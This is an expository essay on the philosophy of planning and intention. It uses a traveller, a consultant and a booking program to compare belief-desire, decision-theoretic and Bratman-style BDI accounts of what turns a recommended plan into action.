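# What a planning agent must represent to act rather than merely recommend

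## The question, an example and the terms

Planning, in philosophy and in artificial intelligence, means working out ahead of time which actions would bring about a goal. An agent is a person or system that acts, and a planning agent acts at least partly on plans. *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990) described the usual division of labour in AI, in which a planner produces a description of actions that should lead to the goal and ideally passes it to a robot, a manufacturing system or some other effector, which follows it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what is needed to get from having a plan to carrying it out. A system that ranks plans well may need only a mechanism that executes the top-ranked plan, or it may also need states that working out a plan does not require.

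A traveller in Paris must be at a meeting in Lyon at 9:00. A travel consultant works out the best route and prints an itinerary: buy a ticket for the six o'clock train, take a taxi to the station at a quarter past five, ride to Lyon, and walk to the client's office. The traveller reads the itinerary and decides to follow it. A booking program receives a copy and buys the ticket. All three now have the same list of steps, but the plan fails if the traveller is still in bed at six, and not if the consultant is. What do the traveller and the program have that the consultant lacks?

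Unlike the traveller, the consultant has no intention about the trip itself. She probably knows the timetable better than the traveller does, and she judged the plan good, since she picked this route over the others. She may even want the traveller to arrive on time, because her fee could depend on it. She is also an agent, since she meant to print an itinerary and printed one. With respect to the trip, though, she is an adviser, which here means a person or system that outputs plans or judgements about plans and does not carry them out. The traveller is an executor, and so is the program, but only for the step of buying tickets.

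### Knowing a recipe and having a plan

To believe something is to take it to be true, such as that the six o'clock train reaches Lyon before nine. To desire something is to want it to be the case. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* presents them as central to how people explain and predict one another, but notes that some philosophers doubt there are any. A goal is an outcome someone might pursue, and an adopted goal is one the agent has settled on pursuing. The traveller may have several desires that bear on tomorrow morning, including a strong one to sleep, but only one has become an adopted goal.

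The word "plan" can mean an abstract structure, roughly a mapping from circumstances to actions, or a state of mind that such a structure describes. The computer scientist Martha Pollack took this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986). Research on constructing plans had worked with abstract structures. Pollack needed the state of mind because she was building SPIRIT, a program that answered questions about computer mail, and a helpful answer depends on what the questioner is trying to do, even when the questioner is mistaken. In her example, a person plans to find out how a friend, Kathy, is feeling by phoning the hospital, unaware that Kathy has gone home. The plan would fail as a set of instructions, but the person still has it and will act on it.

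Pollack's analysis gives six conditions for an agent to have a plan to do something by way of a set of acts. The agent believes that he can perform each act, that performing them will achieve the thing in question, and that each act plays a role in the plan. He also intends to perform each act, to perform them as a way of achieving the thing, and for each to play its role. She went on to develop the view in 1990. Horton and Hirst (1993), in *Knowledge About Planning*, summarise her thesis of that year as the claim that a plan is a set of mental attitudes towards a structured object, and Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, boil the conditions down to four:

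- a belief that doing certain acts would amount to doing the larger action (these acts are the "recipe");
- a belief that the agent can do each of them;
- an intention to do each of them;
- an intention to do the larger action by doing them.

The consultant has the beliefs, except that she believes the traveller, rather than herself, can take each step. She has neither of the intentions. The last condition matters because if the traveller forgets about the meeting and means to catch the same train to visit a sister, he intends most of the steps on the itinerary but has no plan to attend the meeting.

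In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) built the distinction into a design for an artificial agent. Recipes go into a "plan library", which they suggest treating as a subset of the agent's beliefs about which actions are useful for which effects under which conditions. Plans the agent has adopted go into a separate store of intentions. A system with this design could therefore know how to do many things without intending to do any of them.

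Pollack's definition locates the difference between the consultant and the traveller but doesn't quite explain it. Half of its conditions use the word "intends" without analysing it, and a philosopher who thinks an intention is just a suitable combination of desire and belief could accept them all. Pollack also says in a footnote that her definition leaves out commitment over time. Commitment is the tendency of an adopted goal or plan to persist and guide later reasoning until there is reason to drop it. The traveller who adopted the itinerary last night does not weigh Lyon against bed and every other use of the day again at five in the morning. If he hears of a rail strike, he may well reopen the question, which is called reconsideration.

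Philosophers also disagree about whether intention is a state at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats the mental-state view as orthodox and contrasts it with a view that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. In Michael Thompson's version of that view, someone who intends to go to Lyon is already in the process of going, if only very slightly. The traveller would then differ from the consultant by having begun something, and it would be a mistake to look for an extra state inside him. The obvious difficulty is that some intentions, such as an intention to blink at 3:00 tomorrow afternoon, need no preparation, so it is hard to say what has begun. Thompson's defenders can answer that a process can be under way to a very slight degree. Most work on planning agents assumes that intentions are states, as do most of the positions compared here.

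### Direction of fit

The standard way of separating beliefs from desires and intentions also comes from Anscombe. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective's record doesn't match the purchases, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they should match the world. Desires and intentions are like the shopping list because their role is to make the world match them. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

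The Lyon itinerary can fall on either side of this distinction. As the consultant's work, it contains claims about trains, and if the six o'clock doesn't run on Tuesdays, the itinerary is wrong and she should correct it. Once the traveller adopts it, it is also a standard for what he does, so nobody needs to correct it if he oversleeps.

That is a metaphor, and attempts to turn it into a definition have had problems. In 1994 Michael Smith tried to explain it by the roles of the two states. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception that it is not so, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and to dispose the person to make it so. The traveller stops believing he is on the Lyon platform when he sees a sign for Lille, but he still wants to be in Lyon when he sees that he is in Paris.

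In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) reply with cases in which Smith's test gives the wrong answer. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan wants her team to win, but the desire fades as the team starts to lose, so the test counts it as a belief. Counting only perceptions that the person accepts as accurate would fix the driver's case but make the definition of belief circular, because accepting a perception as accurate is itself having a belief. They argue that a similar problem returns when the test concerns which states *ought* to give way, rather than which do.

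I think... 

In ordinary speech, we express belief with "I think", desire with "I want" and intention with "I'm going to". Direction of fit separates only belief from the other two, so it groups the consultant's hope that the traveller arrives with the traveller's intention to go, even though desires and intentions behave differently. Conflicting desires can coexist for years, whereas a new desire not to visit Paris has some tendency to drive out an intention to visit it, as Sobel and Copp observe. Their objections count against direction of fit as a definition, but it is still usable as a rough label, and they agree that beliefs and desires are subject to different norms.

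The content of a state does little to settle whether it works as a belief or a desire. The Alignment Forum essay *Direction of Fit* describes a robot that updated a prior as it shook people's hands, with a single parameter controlling how far it updated. At a low setting the robot kept its prior and shook hands forcefully, while at a high setting it updated completely and its grip became passive and weak. The prior worked like a desire at the low setting and like a belief at the high one because the rest of the system used it differently.

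### What "represent" may mean

If use matters that much, then saying that an agent must *represent* something can mean one of two things. The agent may need an explicit data structure, such as an item in memory with the content "be in Lyon by 9:00", or it may need only some state that plays the right role, whether or not a programmer could point to it.

In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) distinguishes information a system represents from information it has without representing it. One of his examples, taken from Daniel Dennett, is a chess program that a rival designer said "thinks it should get its queen out early", though nothing in the program's memory had that content. Cummins describes several ways the information could still be there. It could lie in the order of operations. If a fault-finding program never checks the capacitors before it has verified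 the power supply, then the fact that it is checking the capacitors carries the information that the power supply is fine. The information could also lie partly in the surroundings, as when a list of left and right turns leads to a particular house without naming its location. Or the program could contain an instruction to bring the queen out early. In that case, Cummins argues, the system executes the rule but does not represent it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without knowing any rule about stretching. He adds that knowing a rule isn't enough to be able to execute it.

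The booking program may well be of this kind. Suppose its code amounts to "when an approved itinerary arrives, buy each ticket on it". It buys the tickets without storing the goal of getting anyone to Lyon. It also stores no record that the traveller approved, but if it can reach the payment step only after he approves, its reaching that step carries that information.

The opposite combination also occurs. In one of Pollack's examples, a user wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file and asks how to restrict the file to faculty. The respondent works out the user's plan and can reply that the command exists but won't keep Tom out, because Tom is the system manager. To do this, the respondent must explicitly represent the user's intention, but it doesn't itself intend to keep Tom out. This is an attributed commitment, one that an adviser represents as belonging to someone else. The consultant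 also represents one if she writes "client is set on the 9:00 meeting" in her file.

So a system can carry out a plan with no explicit record of the goal, and another can hold an explicit record of an intention that isn't its own. The answer to the main question can therefore depend on what "represent" means. If it means having an explicit structure, the booking program is a counterexample to the claim that acting always requires a represented goal. If it means having whatever plays the role of a goal, the claim is easier to defend but risks becoming empty, since anything that reliably buys tickets could count as having the goal of buying them. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that people describe AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as wanting to win, although it has no internal structures corresponding to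 desires or intentions. This functional reading can be more or less demanding, depending on how rich the role is. Cummins requires a belief to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence. A comparable standard for intention would require the state to persist and shape later reasoning, and the simple booking program would fail it.

### Four candidate states

"Acting" also has a range of meanings. A spider crossing a table moves its own legs to get somewhere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) counts this as action in a fairly weak sense, well short of pursuing a goal adopted after assessing one's options. The spider doesn't need a plan to act in this sense, but the dispute is about acting on a plan. Four states might distinguish the traveller from the consultant.

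An *evaluation* is a judgement of how good a plan is. One example is the plan's expected value, which is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The consultant has made an evaluation, but it doesn't determine whether anyone will go.

The traveller has an *adopted goal* when he has settled on attending the meeting. He could have this goal before seeing any itinerary and keep it after the six o'clock train is cancelled.

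A *partial plan* is a plan the agent has adopted but not yet fully specified, and it limits how the agent can fill in the remaining details. Once the traveller has decided to take the six o'clock train, he can leave breakfast undecided, but he can't plan a breakfast meeting in Paris at seven.

An *action-initiating state* turns a plan the agent already has into movement or a command at a particular moment. At five o'clock the traveller can have the goal and the whole plan and still be lying in bed. Many philosophers call his intention the night before to catch the morning train a distal intention, and an intention to get up now a proximal one. For the booking program, the counterpart might simply be the call that submits the payment.

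One could argue that an agent needs only evaluation, connected in some way to its limbs, to act on a plan. In his theory of intention, Bratman holds that planning creatures like us also need adopted goals and partial plans, and other philosophers and psychologists add a state that starts the movement. Which of these four does acting on a plan require?

The other question is which of these states an adviser needs. Holden Karnofsky contrasts a tool, which displays its best plan, with an agent, which executes it. This suggests that an adviser can do without commitment to the plan. The consultant seems to fit this, but she had to keep the 9:00 meeting fixed while she compared trains, and she may have put off planning the walk to the office until she knew the station. It is harder to say whether that was the traveller's commitment, which she had only recorded in her file, or a small one of her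 own. If good advice requires some of the same states as action, limiting a system to advice would not prevent it from having those states.

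## The view that beliefs and preferences are enough for acting

Suppose the traveller gets up at five. He believes the six o'clock train will reach Lyon in time, and he wants to be in Lyon more than he wants to sleep. That belief and that preference are enough to explain why he got up, and it isn't obvious what an intention would add. Some philosophers have therefore tried to define intention in terms of desires and beliefs, and decision theorists mostly leave it out of their models.

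### Building intention from desire and belief

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made the classic attempt in the first paper of *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of his work from 1963 onwards. He argued that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, a moral view or a passing urge, and believes that what he is doing is of that kind. The attitude and belief must also cause the action, because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. If the traveller also wants to avoid a neighbour who calls at half past five, he has two reasons to leave early, but perhaps only one of them caused him to do so.

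On this account, the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" redescribes his churchgoing in terms of its reason, for instance as an attempt to please his mother, rather than naming a state in James.

That works only if there is an action to redescribe. At midnight the traveller intends to catch the train but has done nothing about it. Davidson came to see such cases as the hardest part of the subject, and in "Intending" (1978) he considered and rejected several explanations of them. An intention isn't a promise to oneself, since people who change their minds don't normally owe themselves an apology. It isn't a belief that one will succeed. Someone pressing hard to make ten carbon copies may doubt that all ten are legible, but if they are, he is making them intentionally. An intention also isn't just a desire. A person can want to go to London next week and be able to go, but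 not intend to because the trip would interfere with other things.

Davidson's own answer was that an intention is a kind of judgement. A desire for something sweet corresponds to the judgement that eating this candy is good in one respect. It would be foolish to act on that judgement alone, since the candy may also be poisonous. An intention is an "all-out" judgement that an action of one's own is desirable, not just desirable in one respect, given what one believes about the future. Davidson compares it to an interim report and says it needn't resemble a resolve or a commitment. If the traveller's view of the morning turns out to be wrong, he generally has no reason to act as he intended.

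Davidson's account only partly reduces intentions to desires and beliefs. He puts intending and wanting in the same family of attitudes, but concedes that he hasn't shown how to pick out intentions without using the concept of intention or will.

In 1973, Robert Audi proposed reducing intention to beliefs and desires. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman lists him among the philosophers who explicitly make this reduction, and remarks that Davidson's commitment to that tradition had waned. On Audi's account, roughly, a traveller intends to take the train if he believes he will, or probably will, and wants to do so more than he wants anything he takes to be incompatible with it. The belief distinguishes intending from hoping. According to Hist-Analytic, a website on analytic philosophy, Audi's idea is that the two differ in how likely the person thinks the outcome is.

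There are counterexamples to defining an intention as a strongest desire plus the belief that one will act on it. A man may want above all to go to a party, and expect to go because he knows himself, without having decided to go. People also intend things they think unlikely. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) mentions a basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line as time runs out. His teammates would be upset to hear afterwards that he hadn't intended the ball to go in.

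Sinhababu therefore weakens the belief. On his account it is enough for an intention that

- the agent desires some outcome;
- he believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in it would make the outcome more likely;
- if he came to believe the situation had arisen, the desire and belief would set him going without further reasoning.

The third condition seems to deal with the undecided partygoer, who still has some reasoning to do. It also rules out desires too weak to outweigh competing ones. In this theory, the force of a desire is its strength multiplied by how much the behaviour would raise the chance of satisfying it. Suppose the traveller's desire to attend has strength 100, and getting up raises his chance of attending from zero to 0.9. The desire then has a force of 90, which outweighs a desire for sleep of strength 60, even though staying in bed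 is certain to satisfy that desire.

Sinhababu accepts that someone could build an artificial intelligence whose intentions are not composed of beliefs and desires. But if a desire and a belief in the right arrangement are enough, acting doesn't require anything more.

### Choosing by expected value

Decision theory represents beliefs as probabilities and preferences as numerical values. Its rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value.

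Suppose the railway cancels the six o'clock train the evening before, and two options remain. Attending the meeting is worth 100 to the traveller and missing it is worth nothing. The night train arrives on time with probability 0.95 and costs 30, while the early flight arrives on time with probability 0.85 and costs 20.

- Night train: 0.95 × 100 − 30 = 65
- Flight: 0.85 × 100 − 20 = 65
- Staying at home: 0

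So he should travel, but the rule gives him no way to choose between the train and the flight. This may seem to prove that he needs another state, since a decision for the train goes beyond his beliefs and preferences. The usual reply is that any arbitrary tie-break will do, such as taking the first option on the list or tossing a coin. Neither procedure requires a new kind of attitude, and since the options are equally good, he loses nothing either way.

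If the coin toss selects the train and he pays 30 for a ticket he can't return, he will stick to the train without needing any resolve. When he next compares the options, he leaves out money already spent, so the train is now worth 95 and the flight still 65. With a refundable ticket the tie would remain, but he could switch for free. If switching had a cost, he would include it in the comparison and have a reason to stay with the train. An agent with fixed preferences that could evaluate everything exactly, including its own later choices, would lose nothing by choosing afresh at every step.

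The reply is less convincing if something depends on the choice before he has paid. Suppose he tells a colleague to meet him off the night train. He now has to remember which way the coin fell, and a memory that guides his next steps begins to look like an adopted plan. A defender of the view that beliefs and preferences are enough would say the memory is just a belief about what he told her, combined with a desire not to leave her waiting in the wrong place. That seems a fair answer here, but it works only if a suitable desire can be found in each case.

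Bratman objects more generally that even a predominant desire doesn't imply that the agent has settled the matter. Boella (2002), in *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents*, tries to answer this objection with a design for an artificial planner. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) The planner begins with outline plans such as "travel overnight". Each has a range of expected values, because the details could make it better or worse. The planner fills in details step by step and discards any plan whose best case is worse than another's worst case. A supervising module stops the process when the drawbacks of more planning would outweigh the benefits, and an execution module picks at random among the detailed versions of the winning plan.

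Boella's account includes no basic state of commitment. In it, a decision stays settled because the supervising module blocks the search for a different solution. The proposal is neat, but being prevented from reopening a question is much of what Bratman means by commitment, so Boella may have found a mechanism for commitment rather than a way to do without it.

### Policies and strategies

An agent can follow a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, instead of calculating what to do at each moment. The traveller's policy might include "if you are at home and it is five, get up", "if you are on the platform and the train is in, board" and "if the flight is cancelled, phone the client". He could follow it all the way to Lyon without consulting any stored goal.

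Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, uses a similar object called a strategy. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, illustrates it with a couple choosing between a football match and a concert. The girl chooses first and the boy sees her choice. Both value going to the football together at 2, going to the concert together at 1 and going separately at 0. She works backwards from his choice to hers and picks football, because he will follow her either way. His strategy is "football if she chose football, concert if she chose concert", which includes the concert half even though he'll never use it.

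Roy argues that for an ideal agent such strategies do everything that plans do. He takes the features Bratman attributes to plans one at a time:

- People leave plans incomplete because they can't work out every detail in advance, but an ideal agent can.
- General aims rank above particular means in a plan. An ideal agent's values for outcomes already include those priorities.
- A plan shouldn't contain conflicting intentions, and a strategy can't, because it assigns one action to each decision point.
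- Plans narrow the options a person considers later. With a complete strategy there is nothing left to consider.
- Plans resist reconsideration. An ideal agent has allowed beforehand for any information that might turn up, so it has no occasion to reconsider.

These agents have complete and consistent preferences, can calculate without limit or effort, and always do what is best for them. Roy himself thinks plans matter for agents with limited time and reasoning power.

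The comparison also fails to explain, even for ideal agents, what it is to adopt a strategy. The consultant could write out a complete strategy for the traveller, covering strikes, fog and lost tickets, and still not go to Lyon, because a strategy controls what someone does only once he has adopted it. The ideal agent could avoid adopting anything by recalculating at each decision point and doing whatever comes out best. It would then need only a reliable connection between the result of the calculation and its limbs.

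### Lumer's argument against a separate executive state

The philosopher Alfred Mele proposed that a judgement of what is best normally causes an intention, as a distinct state, and that the intention then causes the action. Lumer (2011), in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, replies that this intermediate state would be superfluous, because the judgement could directly set the target for the mechanism that produces movement, much as turning a dial sets the target for a thermostat. He argues that superfluous features are rare in living things, so the extra state probably doesn't exist. Lumer rates this argument as medium in strength, because evolution does sometimes leave superfluous features in place. He adds that if the extra state did exist, it would only be the first step in carrying out the judgement, which would already be in control.

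Lumer accepts that there are intentions, and holds that a real one has two functions. The "volitive" function is to sum up what the person wants, given his desires and beliefs, and the "executive" function is to control what he does. Someone whose intentions had only the volitive function could only watch as his desires went unfulfilled. If they had only the executive function, his behaviour would be controlled, but not by him. Lumer imagines creatures bred to carry out their masters' orders, who form an executive state whenever they hear "do this!" and never have any wishes of their own about what to do. He denies that these states are intentions. He objects to splitting the two functions between a judgement and a separate state, when one state can perform both.

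The argument from superfluity depends on the assumption that the judgement completely controls the state that follows. Mele claimed that the judgement produces the intention *by default*, so the judgement can occur without the intention following.

### Judging one thing best and doing another

At five o'clock the traveller may think clearly that getting up is better, all things considered, and still stay in bed. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. It is the main objection to the economical view, because if someone can judge a plan best and not follow it, evaluation doesn't seem to be enough for acting.

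Plato's Socrates denied that this ever happens, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* recounts. On his view, the traveller can't really believe that getting up is better. Davidson was absolutely certain that people sometimes act against their better judgment with a clear head, and gave an example that involves no tempting pleasure. A man who has just settled into bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, on the whole, he'd do better to stay in bed, since his teeth are strong and getting up may spoil his night, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

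The difficulty is that three plausible claims seem to contradict one another:

1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes he is free to do either, he will do the first if he does either intentionally.
2. If he judges the first better, he wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes act intentionally against their own judgement of what is better.

Davidson keeps all three by distinguishing judgements relative to reasons from unconditional judgements. A falling barometer makes rain likely and a red evening sky makes it unlikely, but neither fact alone justifies an unconditional conclusion about whether it will rain. Similarly, "given everything I know, getting up is better" is relative to reasons, so it doesn't contradict the unconditional judgement "staying in bed is better", which is the kind that goes with action. The traveller makes both judgements, which is irrational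 but not contradictory. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the fault as a breach of the "principle of continence", which requires people to act on all available considerations. Their example is someone who eats a cake because it's delicious and ignores its effect on her health.

This solution creates a problem for the view that beliefs and preferences are enough. The calculation that put travelling at 65 and staying at home at 0 looks like a judgement relative to reasons, and Davidson says that reasoning which stops there is "practical only in its subject, not in its issue". The same phrase would also describe the consultant's itinerary. Something has to come after the evaluation. Davidson calls it a further judgement, but a critic can fairly suspect that it is actually an intention.

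A more modest reply is to give up the second claim. Desires move people according to their strength, which needn't match their judgement. By Sinhababu's formula, the warm bed may motivate the traveller more at five in the morning than the meeting does. Desires and beliefs still explain everything he does, but a decision theorist can no longer assume that the traveller's considered ranking will predict it. Lumer instead treats weakness of will as a case where the executive function exists but doesn't work properly.

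A separate state of intention would probably do no better, because the traveller could intend to get up and still lie there. Davidson raises a similar problem for those who picture the will as a judge deciding between reason and desire, since they have to explain how the will can judge one course better and choose the other. So weakness of will shows that people can act against their own evaluations, but it doesn't show that a distinct intention is what normally makes them act in line with those evaluations. A machine that always executes its top-ranked option may never act against its evaluation.

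### Where the output goes

Suppose the consultant's office has a program that holds the probabilities, costs and values for the trip. The program is an adviser when its output goes to a printer, and the executor for the step of buying the ticket when the same output goes to the payment system. The calculation is the same in both cases, so on the economical view the two differ only in where the output goes. The one small exception is that the payment system needs a tie-break, because it has to buy either the night train or the flight, while the printer can list both at 65.

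The program's table doesn't have to include who will act. It can list "night train, 65", and the wiring determines whose action follows. This answers the possible objection that an intention concerns the agent's own future actions, as it does for Davidson, whereas the printed figures concern the traveller's.

The values also belong to the traveller, since his attendance has no value to the program. Lumer would presumably compare the program to the creatures bred to obey and deny that it intends anything. A defender of the economical view can agree that "intends" is the wrong word, but the program still bought a ticket, and apart from the tie-break it needed no internal state that the printing version lacked.

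## The view that acting requires adopted goals and partial plans

The office program buys a ticket as soon as it finishes calculating, but the traveller has hours between deciding in the afternoon and leaving at night, when he has other things to do and other people asking for his time. Michael Bratman's planning theory, set out in a 1987 book, is largely about this period between deciding and acting. Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, and thinks that understanding an intention requires looking at how it shapes later reasoning as well as the movement it eventually produces.

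It is the afternoon before the meeting, and the six o'clock train won't run. The traveller has estimated the night train and the early flight at 65 each, and has tossed a coin to choose the night train, which leaves at ten. He hasn't booked a berth yet. The toss didn't change his estimates, but on Bratman's account the question of how to travel is now settled, so he stops comparing the options. He tends not to reconsider his plan unless something turns up that bears on it. He has new problems to solve, such as finding a berth and getting to the station, and he has a reason not to consider anything that would keep him in Paris after ten.

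The traveller can also build on his plan. Bratman and colleagues point out that someone who has decided to attend a meeting can usually reason on the assumption that she will be there. Similarly, the traveller can promise his client to bring the contracts in person. The consultant has the same two figures of 65, but they don't commit her to doing anything at ten.

### Consistency, coherence and gaps

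Other things being equal, a person's plans should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. Roughly, she should be able to carry them all out together in a world where her beliefs are true. Her plans should also be means-end coherent, which means that over time she must fill in at least as much detail as she thinks they need to succeed. The traveller can be coherent without a berth at three in the afternoon, but if he believes that he can't board without one and that sales close at eight, still having none at eight will make him incoherent.

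Neither demand applies to recipes. The consultant can helpfully list both the night train and the flight, but the traveller would be making a mistake if he planned to take both. So one way to test whether a list of steps is someone's plan is to ask whether that person would be at fault if it conflicted with their other lists.

A plan can leave stretches of time empty, and it can set an end without specifying the means. Bratman and colleagues call the second kind of incompleteness structural partiality and consider it more important. How much a plan leaves open affects which other plans it conflicts with. In their example, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the method of payment open, since one could use a credit card.

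Earlier planning programs such as NOAH also used partial plans, but only as a stage in producing a finished one. Bratman and his co-authors want agents to *act* on plans that are still partial. A consultant's rough draft is like NOAH's partial plans, whereas a traveller packs his bag because of a plan that doesn't yet include a berth.

### How the 1988 design works

Research on planning had concentrated on finding means to a goal, and mostly assumed that the world would not change while the program worked. Decision theory dealt with choosing among options but took those options as given. Bratman and colleagues wanted an agent that could both find means and choose among options while the world kept changing. Besides the stores of beliefs, desires, recipes and adopted plans, their design has several processes, and the example of the traveller's afternoon uses all of them.

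The *means-end reasoner* takes each partial plan and proposes ways of completing it. For the night train, it might propose phoning to reserve a berth or going to the ticket office at seven. It should not propose paying for a berth at the station kiosk after lunch tomorrow, because that would be too late. The reasoner can run at any time, but it must run when a plan is in danger of becoming incoherent, which here means shortly before eight at the latest.

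The *compatibility filter* compares each proposal with the plans the traveller already has. He is collecting his daughter at seven, so the filter rules out going to the ticket office. He could also phone either the railway or an agency. Both options are compatible with his plans, so they go on to *deliberation*, which weighs them against each other. He forms an intention to phone the railway, which becomes part of the plan for the night train.

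At half past five, before he has made the call, a friend invites him to dinner at nine. Because dinner isn't a means to anything he has planned, it enters as an option through the *opportunity analyser*, which proposes options when something in the world changes. Dinner clashes with the departure, so the filter rejects it before he considers how much he would enjoy it.

A *filter override mechanism* runs alongside the filter and contains conditions under which an option should be considered even though it conflicts with a plan. An ordinary dinner meets none of them. But if the friend mentions that the client from Lyon is in Paris and will be at the dinner, that could make the journey unnecessary, and a sensible override mechanism would respond. The traveller would then compare the dinner with the night train, and might still decide to catch the train.

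If the railway cancels the night train too, he has to drop that plan. He is still set on being in Lyon by nine, so the larger plan now lacks a means, and the means-end reasoner starts again. It will probably find the flight. If the dropped plan had served no larger one, he would not have had to replace it, though the desire behind it might have led to something later if an opportunity came along.

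Filtering options saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberating about them. Bratman and colleagues suggest simple checks, such as whether two activities overlap in time and place, and they accept that a quick filter may let through some options that conflict with the agent's plans and block some that don't.

### What the filter costs

The traveller may have lost something by turning down dinner without thinking about it. Dinner would have ruled out the night train but not the early flight, which was worth as much to him. If dinner was worth 40 and the values simply add up, the flight and dinner together were worth 105, against 65 for the train alone. He hadn't paid for anything yet, so an agent that recalculated everything when the phone rang would have switched to the flight.

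Bratman and colleagues expect losses like this and illustrate them with an imaginary robot, Rosie, which repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube, assuming the old one has burnt out. They call Rosie cautious when it reconsiders its plan because of a conflicting option, and bold when it carries on regardless.

| What Rosie finds | What it does | Does that pay? |
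|---|---|---|
| Someone had turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up instead | Yes, it is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders at length, and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, nothing changed |
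| A spare tube on site, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube on site, slightly better, and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A spare tube on site, slightly better, but comparing would disrupt important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie does something worse than an alternative it knows about and would have chosen if it had deliberated. They don't count this as a design flaw, because deliberating would have cost more than the better tube was worth. The missed dinner looks more like the second-to-last case, unless rethinking the journey would have cost the traveller more than 40.

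No designer can eliminate the bad cases. If Rosie reconsiders more readily, it misses fewer chances but wastes more time, and reconsidering less readily has the opposite effect. According to a footnote in the paper, an agent that deliberated only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change might as well skip deliberating and always take the new option.

An agent with limited time needs some way to avoid thinking about everything, and adopted plans are one way, but this does not show that acting *requires* them. Bratman and colleagues themselves mention other ways, such as building in responses worked out in advance, so that the agent hardly has to reason when it acts, or calculating how much deliberation a decision is worth. Adopted plans seem well suited to tasks that last for hours and change as they go, but the 1988 paper is an outline with several components still to be designed,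 and Rosie is a thought experiment.

### Intention as a goal that persists

Bratman regards intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1991) followed him in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* and made intention a basic element of their logic. A year earlier, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque had tried to get the same behaviour with fewer basic elements by defining intention in terms of beliefs, goals and time. Their main idea was to specify when an agent may drop a goal.

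Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives their definitions in full, and a lighter notation is enough to state them. Let x be an agent and p a statement such as "the traveller is in Lyon". B(p) means that x believes p, and G(p) that p holds in every course of events x is choosing. "Later p" means that p is false now but will become true, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. A persistent goal, PG(p), is then:

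```
PG(p) ≡ G(later p) ∧ B(¬p)
        ∧ ( [B(p) ∨ B(□¬p)] before [¬G(later p)] )
```

x's goal that p is persistent if x believes p isn't true yet and won't drop the goal until x believes either that p is true or that it never will be. If the traveller would give up on Lyon merely because he felt tired, his goal isn't persistent.

An intention to do an action a is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

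```
Intend(a) ≡ PG( done[ B(next a)?; a ] )
```

Here "done" means that x has just done what is in the brackets, and "next a" means that a is about to happen. The question mark marks a test that must succeed at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". So x is committed to having believed that a was about to happen and then having done a. The belief requirement excludes accidents. A man who boards the Lyon train thinking it goes to Lille has not done what someone who intends to board the Lyon train is committed to doing, because he did not believe he was about to board that train.

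These commitments are hard to drop. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) call an agent with such commitments fanatical, and also allow it to drop a goal when it comes to believe that the reason for the goal no longer holds. The traveller can then intend to book a berth because he is taking the night train, and take the night train because he wants to be in Lyon by nine. If the client cancels, he can drop all of these goals. They also require the belief to accompany the action throughout, not just precede it.

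The definitions separate what the traveller intends from what he merely foresees. He believes that the night train will leave him tired, and a good evaluation should take that into account. But being tired was never a persistent goal of his, so if he learned that the berths were comfortable, he would stop expecting to be tired and would have no remaining goal of being tired. Creel notes that this solves the problem of foreseen side effects in many cases but, as Cohen and Levesque admit, not in all.

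### An adviser with a persistent goal

Suppose the consultant gets her fee only if the traveller arrives. She may well have a persistent goal that he be in Lyon by nine. She believes he isn't there yet, has the goal that he will be, and won't drop it until she thinks he has arrived or can't. The definition of a persistent goal doesn't require the goal to be about her own actions.

However, she can't intend his boarding the train. For x to have *done* an action, the action must have happened and x must have been its agent. In this logic each basic event has exactly one agent, and the traveller is the agent of his own boarding, so the consultant hasn't done it in any course of events. Her goals have to hold in courses of events that she believes possible, so she can't have doing it as a goal, let alone a persistent one. She can intend to print the itinerary, or to phone him at nine to make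 sure he is up and packed.

Cohen and Levesque also define an intention to bring about a state of affairs, but she doesn't intend his *being in Lyon* in that sense either. That definition requires her to believe that some sequence of her own actions will end with him there, and he has to do several things himself between her last phone call and his arrival. Philosophers dispute whether people can intend what others do in some looser sense.

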